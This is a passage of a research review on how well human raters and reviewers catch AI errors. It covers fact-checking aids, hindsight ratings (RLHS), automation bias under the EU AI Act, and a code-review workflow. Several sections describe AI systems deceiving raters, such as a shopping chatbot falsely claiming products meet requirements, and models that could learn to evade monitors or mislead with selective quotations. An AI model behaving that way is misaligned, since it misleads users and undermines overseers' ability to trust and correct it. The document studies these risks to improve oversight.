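Accuracy was highest when the checker decided the sentences on which it was confident and a majority of raters with quotations decided the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone and 89.3% when the raters had no help. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Xu and colleagues divided a wider range of questions in a similar way, without giving raters any help, and gained only 0.4 points over the model alone. On their deception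 questions, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

The experiment changed only the cues, and each camp can explain part of the results. Anchoring predicts that raters will move towards a verdict they can see. Gigerenzer's school would recommend showing the more valid cues and leaving out a verdict that is wrong 40% of the time. It would also be less surprised that quotations helped but the AI-written research questions in Recchia and colleagues' experiment didn't, since a quotation can settle a question that a novice wouldn't know how to research.

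### Paying raters and letting them practise

Jain and colleagues also tested whether raters weren't trying hard enough by offering some of them a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance, and the bonus didn't reduce overreliance on the checker's verdict. It did seem to help unaided raters on the sentences the checker got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Overall, the bonus helped these raters less than better cues did. But an all-or-nothing bonus is an imperfect test of effort, because someone who expects to get two in three right may see little point in trying for it.

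Practice may have improved accuracy more than either kind of assistance. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round, though some of the increase may have come from less able raters dropping out. In the later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with its confidence level made raters significantly less accurate.

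The redesign helped beginners, but the raters' own improvement later exceeded the benefit of the redesign. This is some evidence against the claim that changing the task works better than correcting the person. It also means that a developer can't rely on a single test of a rating screen for years.

### Rating after the outcome is known

Even an experienced rater has to guess how advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this guess is a weak point because the model being rated can influence it. In their main example, a shopping chatbot can see the full specifications of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. If the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it, the chatbot can earn a high rating by claiming that two do.

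In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS, the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. The customer makes a choice, another model simulates what happens next, and the rater then judges the conversation. The difference between the two kinds of rating is roughly

immediate rating = E[benefit | what the rater believes after the conversation]

hindsight rating = E[benefit | what happens after the customer acts]

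When raters score a chatbot on the outcome they expect, the chatbot can raise its score by making them too optimistic. Showing them a simulated outcome before they rate prevents this, provided the model simulating the outcome isn't given what the chatbot said. The simulation may be inaccurate, but distorting the facts won't raise the chatbot's score.

To measure the real benefit, Liang and colleagues scored a purchase that failed the customer's requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. For a suitable purchase, they divided the lowest price of any suitable product by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television cost $900 and the customer paid $1,200 for another, the score would be 0.75.

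In the main shopping experiment, customers' satisfaction rose during training with immediate ratings, but the real benefit to them fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Both measures rose with hindsight ratings. In tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice, immediate ratings also reduced the real benefit, while hindsight ratings increased it.

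Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers and raters in training. In a separate study, people who used the finished chatbots got better outcomes from the one trained on hindsight and were more satisfied with it. This is evidence that the method can produce a better chatbot, but it doesn't measure how much a simulated outcome improves a human rater's judgment.

Hindsight gives raters a cue that the chatbot didn't write. It could also serve as feedback, if raters learned from the outcomes which kinds of advice to distrust. Gigerenzer's school would expect it to help because it ties ratings to a measurable goal. Kahneman and Klein's second condition for skilled intuition, an adequate opportunity to learn, also suggests it would help. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme would warn of outcome bias, because raters may mark down good advice that turned out badly.

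This bias is less harmful than it sounds when the luck involved is ordinary. Suppose one restaurant is good on 90% of visits and another on 60%. A rater who sees one visit to each will rate the better restaurant higher 36% of the time, the worse one higher 6% of the time, and the two equally 58% of the time. More ratings will make the right ranking clearer.

Rare disasters are harder for raters to account for. Suppose a coding agent takes a shortcut that saves a minute but deletes a customer's data once in 1,000 uses. Raters who judge by results will prefer the shortcut in 999 comparisons out of 1,000. More ratings won't help, because each comparison records only which output did better, not by how much. Developers would need to show raters many possible outcomes at once, including the worst, or ask them to score how bad each outcome is.

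### Rating as a survey

Raters also respond to the wording of the question and to what they believe about the system. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as a form of both survey, which collects people's views, and content moderation, which applies rules about what is acceptable. They examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders with different values to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

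If the instructions tell raters to prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous, a rater who chooses the refusal may be expressing a preference or just following the rule. Someone looking for bias in the ratings can't tell which without seeing the instructions. The same problem arises when raters favor long answers or lists, which some companies' guidelines might ask them to reward. A survey researcher would want to know the exact question, the order of the options, who answered, and how many people declined.

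Raters' beliefs about an AI system can also change their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's preferences depended on how capable they thought an AI agent was, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. For example, a rater might prefer that a robot take a short route along a ledge if they think it rarely slips, but a longer route if they think it often does. Two raters with the same values could disagree because only one knows the robot's record, and telling both the record would remove that disagreement.

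Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three interventions meant to make the preferences people express better match the model chosen to learn from them. The first alters the cues by showing people the quantities the model uses, the second corrects the person by training them to follow the model, and the third alters the task by changing the question. A closer match would make values easier to recover from ratings if people do have settled values, but it wouldn't create a preference where the rater has none, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues is sometimes the case.

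The survey approach fits Gigerenzer's view of the Linda problem, but it doesn't belong to either camp. D'Alonzo and colleagues studied documents and did not measure raters' accuracy. Their work is a reason to publish the questions, but it does not show which wording produces the best ratings.

### When the model adapts to the new task

None of the experiments on evidence, subtasks or hindsight trained a model on human ratings collected under the new design and then checked whether different raters could still judge its outputs. The Gemini sentences came from a public chatbot, so ordinary training had probably shaped them, but not to get past raters who had this fact-checker. Liang and colleagues did train their chatbots on ratings, but the raters were simulated.

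The closest test with people is the set of 17 deception conversations in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Raters judged them correctly about 51% of the time without help and 69% with the model's two answers, while the model alone was right about 82% of the time. Developers had not trained those assistants to win these raters' approval, and 17 conversations are too few to support firm conclusions.

Training could defeat each of these designs. If a model learns to evade the monitor, the monitor might miss 8 of the 10 faulty outputs and still flag 95 sound ones. Only 2 of its 97 flags would then be correct, and a reviewer given the old counts would be misled even if they understood them perfectly. A model rated on quotations could favour claims that a real but selective quotation seems to support, as in some of the misleading arguments that Wen and colleagues collected. If raters check subtasks,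 the model could give answers whose parts are each correct but which mislead as a whole. If raters judge with hindsight from a simulation, it could move the harm to a time or a person that the simulation leaves out.

Wen and colleagues' method would show how serious these problems are. Researchers could train copies of one model on human ratings from a plain form, a form with quotations, a form with subtasks and a form with simulated outcomes. New raters would then use each copy's form to judge its wrong outputs from before and after training. As with trained debaters, researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme would expect false approvals to rise under every design, and Gigerenzer's school would expect a smaller rise where raters can check something the model doesn't control. The experiment should also record how often the fact-checker finds a quotation that settles whether a claim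 is true. If this happens less often as training goes on, the model may be making more claims that nobody can check, even if raters remain accurate on the claims they can check.

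## How well human review catches AI errors, and what improves it

Once a model is in use, people review its work and advice, such as a recommendation to refuse someone a loan. Lawmakers rely on these reviewers as a safeguard, and those in the European Union have named in legislation one error that reviewers are likely to make.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in education, credit scoring and asylum decisions. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). Under paragraph 4(b), they must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the law calls automation bias.

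The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. An amending regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the Act's history to explain the choice. The duty in Article 14(4)(b) falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses it, which controls workload, training and accountability. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this organisation should share the duty. They also worry that providers will only add an on-screen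 notice, which they consider too little because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

Enforcement will be difficult because a single wrong approval doesn't prove bias. Investigators would usually need to examine many decisions and know the right answer to each. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer who approves the list has ignored the provider's threshold, but may still have judged fairly under EU discrimination law, which relies less on such figures. Whether the reviewer made an error depends on the norm applied, as in the rationality debate.

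A law that targets only over-reliance may encourage providers to make reviewers too suspicious of the AI. People already tend to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate (algorithm aversion).

### Whether awareness reduces the error

Paragraph 4(b) makes sense as a safeguard only if people who know about automation bias are better at resisting it. A trial of physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, bears on this assumption. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians took 20 hours of training in AI, including how to spot its errors and keep an independent judgment. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. The newsletter reports that the training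 didn't prevent automation bias. Since all the physicians had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Some evidence suggests that training can help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did. The cadets were about as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, so general suspicion of AI doesn't explain their advantage. But West Point selects its cadets carefully, so the difference may have existed before they arrived.

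Job experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
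|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, very experienced radiologists would get about 71% of the last 40 mammograms right and inexperienced ones 62%. Anyone who copied every suggestion would get 70%. A researcher in the heuristics-and-biases programme can point out that experts gave wrong answers with the evidence in front of them. Gigerenzer's school can reply that the experimenters first taught the radiologists to rely on a cue that was always right, then lowered its validity to 70%.

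Other studies suggest that motivation and effort matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that found it used online workers with no stake or expertise in the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. A warning doesn't reduce that effort, which may be one reason warnings also failed in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

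### What reviewers add and what they spoil

Suppose an AI system is right in a share *a* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct answers. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Review improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. This happens when (1 − a)c is greater than af, where a is the system's accuracy, c is the share of its mistakes that reviewers correct, and f is the share of its correct answers that they overturn. If the system is right 95% of the time and reviewers correct 60% of its mistakes, they make the results worse once they overturn more than about 3.2% of its correct answers.

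*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the usual baseline for how well people and AI perform together, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

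Two tasks from a single study illustrate the difference.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes to reach 90% accuracy. On the hotel reviews, people overturned more correct answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This is discouraging for oversight, because reviewers will be worse than the AI at more and more tasks.

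Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the results. The pattern was similar to that in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI alone. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation and may reflect other features of those experiments.

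Both analyses probably make the combination look slightly too weak, because they compare it with whichever performer scored higher, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high.

### AI assistance in reviewing default judgments

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which review worked well. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a debt case, and the files average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed an amendment first.

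The researchers built an assistant that extracts quotations and tables from the case file. Software checks that each one appears there, and a language model then recommends whether the case meets the requirement, with links to the highlighted passages. Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant, and compared 204 reviews from each group.

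Students with the assistant were right about the requirements 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative improvement of 6.0%, and were 25.9% faster. The table shows five of the seven requirements and an average of all seven, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim made in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
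| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The assistant alone would have provided about four of the five points. The students added roughly one more, which wasn't statistically significant. But based on the 2024 analysis, we would have expected a loss, because the assistant was more accurate than the students.

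The researchers also found that students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it had judged correctly, but they gained more by following correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. The assistant made about 100 mistakes in 1,428 recommendations. If students corrected more than half of those mistakes and still finished only a point ahead of the assistant, they must also have overturned dozens of correct recommendations.

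Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound cases. The published rates for the five requirements that had any defects imply that wrong rejections fell from about 130 to 70, while missed defects fell from 22 to 14. The court, however, has the problem of accepting defective requests. It rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the assistant prevents needless objections than that it would help the court catch bad claims.

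The assistant helped most when students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. It cut errors by 62% for the balance, 48% for the address and 47% for the date of last payment, but by only 5% for comparing the request with the complaint. A highlighted passage makes checking the assistant's answer quicker than finding the answer unaided. Similarly, earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The passages also came from court files, which the assistant couldn't alter. People who researched GPT-4's answers and grew more confident in the wrong ones had no such passage to check.

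Court staff have more experience than the students but less than half as much time, and they would use the assistant for months instead of hours. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court, which could also show whether debt collectors start writing their claims to satisfy the assistant.

### Whether reviewers get worse with use

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is mainly concerned with the effects of long use, and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails.

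The paper cites studies that link continued AI use to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. Developers also report that approving an agent's work is tedious. This evidence makes a decline in reviewers' performance plausible, but brain connectivity during a task doesn't measure skill, and complaints about tedium don't show how many errors people missed. The paper describes no study that followed reviewers of AI agents for months and counted the errors they caught.

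The rest of the argument is a forecast. Tired reviewers approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents will produce more such work, and reviewers will examine it even less closely. Each step is credible, but nobody has yet observed the whole loop.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine only returns pages for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Jain and colleagues' results partly support the objection, because their raters seemed to improve with practice. But some of those raters judged without help, and people who approve agents' work may seldom do that. An employer could test whether this matters by having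 some reviewers work without AI one day a week, then comparing how many planted errors they and the other reviewers catch after six months.

### Four ways to improve review

| Measure | How it is meant to work | Main cost | View of the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and training | Reviewers notice their tendency to defer and resist it | Hours of training, and more rejections of good work | Biased, but able to correct the bias by effort |
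| Recording a judgment first | Reviewers can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen | Extra time on every case | Biased, so the procedure has to protect them |
| Checklists and fast-and-frugal trees | Reviewers look at the most valid cues, in a fixed order | Experts' time to write and update the rules | Capable, given simple rules that fit the task |
| Seeded errors | Reviewers find out which mistakes they miss | Making realistic errors and keeping them out of live work | Able to learn, given valid cues and quick feedback |

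Warnings and training have the weakest support, given the results for physicians.

Having reviewers record their own judgment first has better support. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, an example of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, reduces over-reliance. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent. They will disagree on 34 cases in 100, including seven of the AI's ten mistakes. A second reviewer can then concentrate on those 34 cases, but the AI's other three mistakes get through because the first reviewer made them too.

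Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output may not help if they can quietly change their answers afterwards. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered before and after seeing a model's output. When the output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The estimates are very imprecise, but they suggest that disagreements should go to someone else before the first reviewer can revise. Users may also resist such safeguards, since early evidence suggests that they dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

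Unlike a fast-and-frugal tree, a checklist makes reviewers look at every item. The default-judgment study offers indirect evidence for checklists. Students without the assistant worked from a list and rejected eight of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, while the court rejected none of the six such cases in its sample. But the students also had more time and fresh training, and students with and without the assistant all had the list, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Evidence for trees comes from decisions such as sorting heart patients by risk. An AI agent trained for approval might learn to satisfy every item on a checklist or every test in a tree.

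Seeded errors, also called canaries, are known mistakes that an employer plants in AI output to see whether reviewers catch them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but it reports no trial of the idea. The case for seeding errors rests on Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. If 2% of an agent's changes are faulty and a reviewer checks 50 changes a week, she sees about one real fault a week and may never hear about those she misses. Planting two more each week would triple the number of faults she sees, and she could find out immediately whether she had caught the planted ones.

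Canaries, or planted errors, can also test whether the other measures work, but this takes a fair number of them. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of real ones, and may resent the surveillance if managers use the results to judge their performance.

### Reviewing AI-written code from start to finish

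These measures can work together. Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers download their invoices.

1. Before the agent starts, a developer writes tests. A customer must be able to download an invoice, and a visitor who hasn't logged in must not.
2. The agent finishes, and the team applies a short tree. The first question is whether the change touches payments, logins or customer data. It does, so the change gets a full review.
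3. The reviewer sees the request, the code and the test results, but not the agent's summary. All the tests pass. She records a verdict of "reject" because the code finds an invoice by its number without checking whose it is.
4. She then opens the summary. It states that only logged-in customers can download invoices, and links to the line that ensures this. The statement is true but doesn't answer her objection. Had she read it first, she might have stopped there.
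5. She settles the matter with a new test, in which one customer asks for another's invoice. The download succeeds, so she returns the change with the test attached. The agent adds the missing check, and all the tests pass.
6. She goes through a checklist of things that might be absent from the code, such as limits on repeated requests. Neither the agent nor a passing test will point out something that nobody thought to include. A second reviewer then approves the change.
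7. Each week, she also reviews a few old changes with planted faults, in a copy of the program that nobody can release, and learns at once which faults she missed.
8. Each month, the team traces every fault that reached customers to the step that let it through, and revises the tests, the tree or the checklist.

In the terms of *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the review of a single change would be real-time oversight and the monthly revision would be systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge both by whether they reduce harm.

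The tree saves time but leaves some changes without a full review. Suppose the agent makes 200 changes a month, ten of them with faults that the tests miss. The tree sends 60 changes to full review, including eight of the faulty ones. At 40 minutes each, these reviews take 40 hours, and reviewers who catch 75% of faults find six. Reviewing all 200 changes would take 133 hours and find seven or eight, if reviewers still caught 75%. If the extra work lowered their catch rate below 60%, they would find fewer than six. The team could check for this by comparing how many planted faults reviewers catch in busy and quiet weeks.

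The team can't use planted faults to find out what the tree lets through, because nobody reads those 140 changes closely. If the team picked ten of them at random each month for a full review, it would find a real fault only about once every nine months. It will learn more from faults that customers report, if it records which branch of the tree each one passed through.
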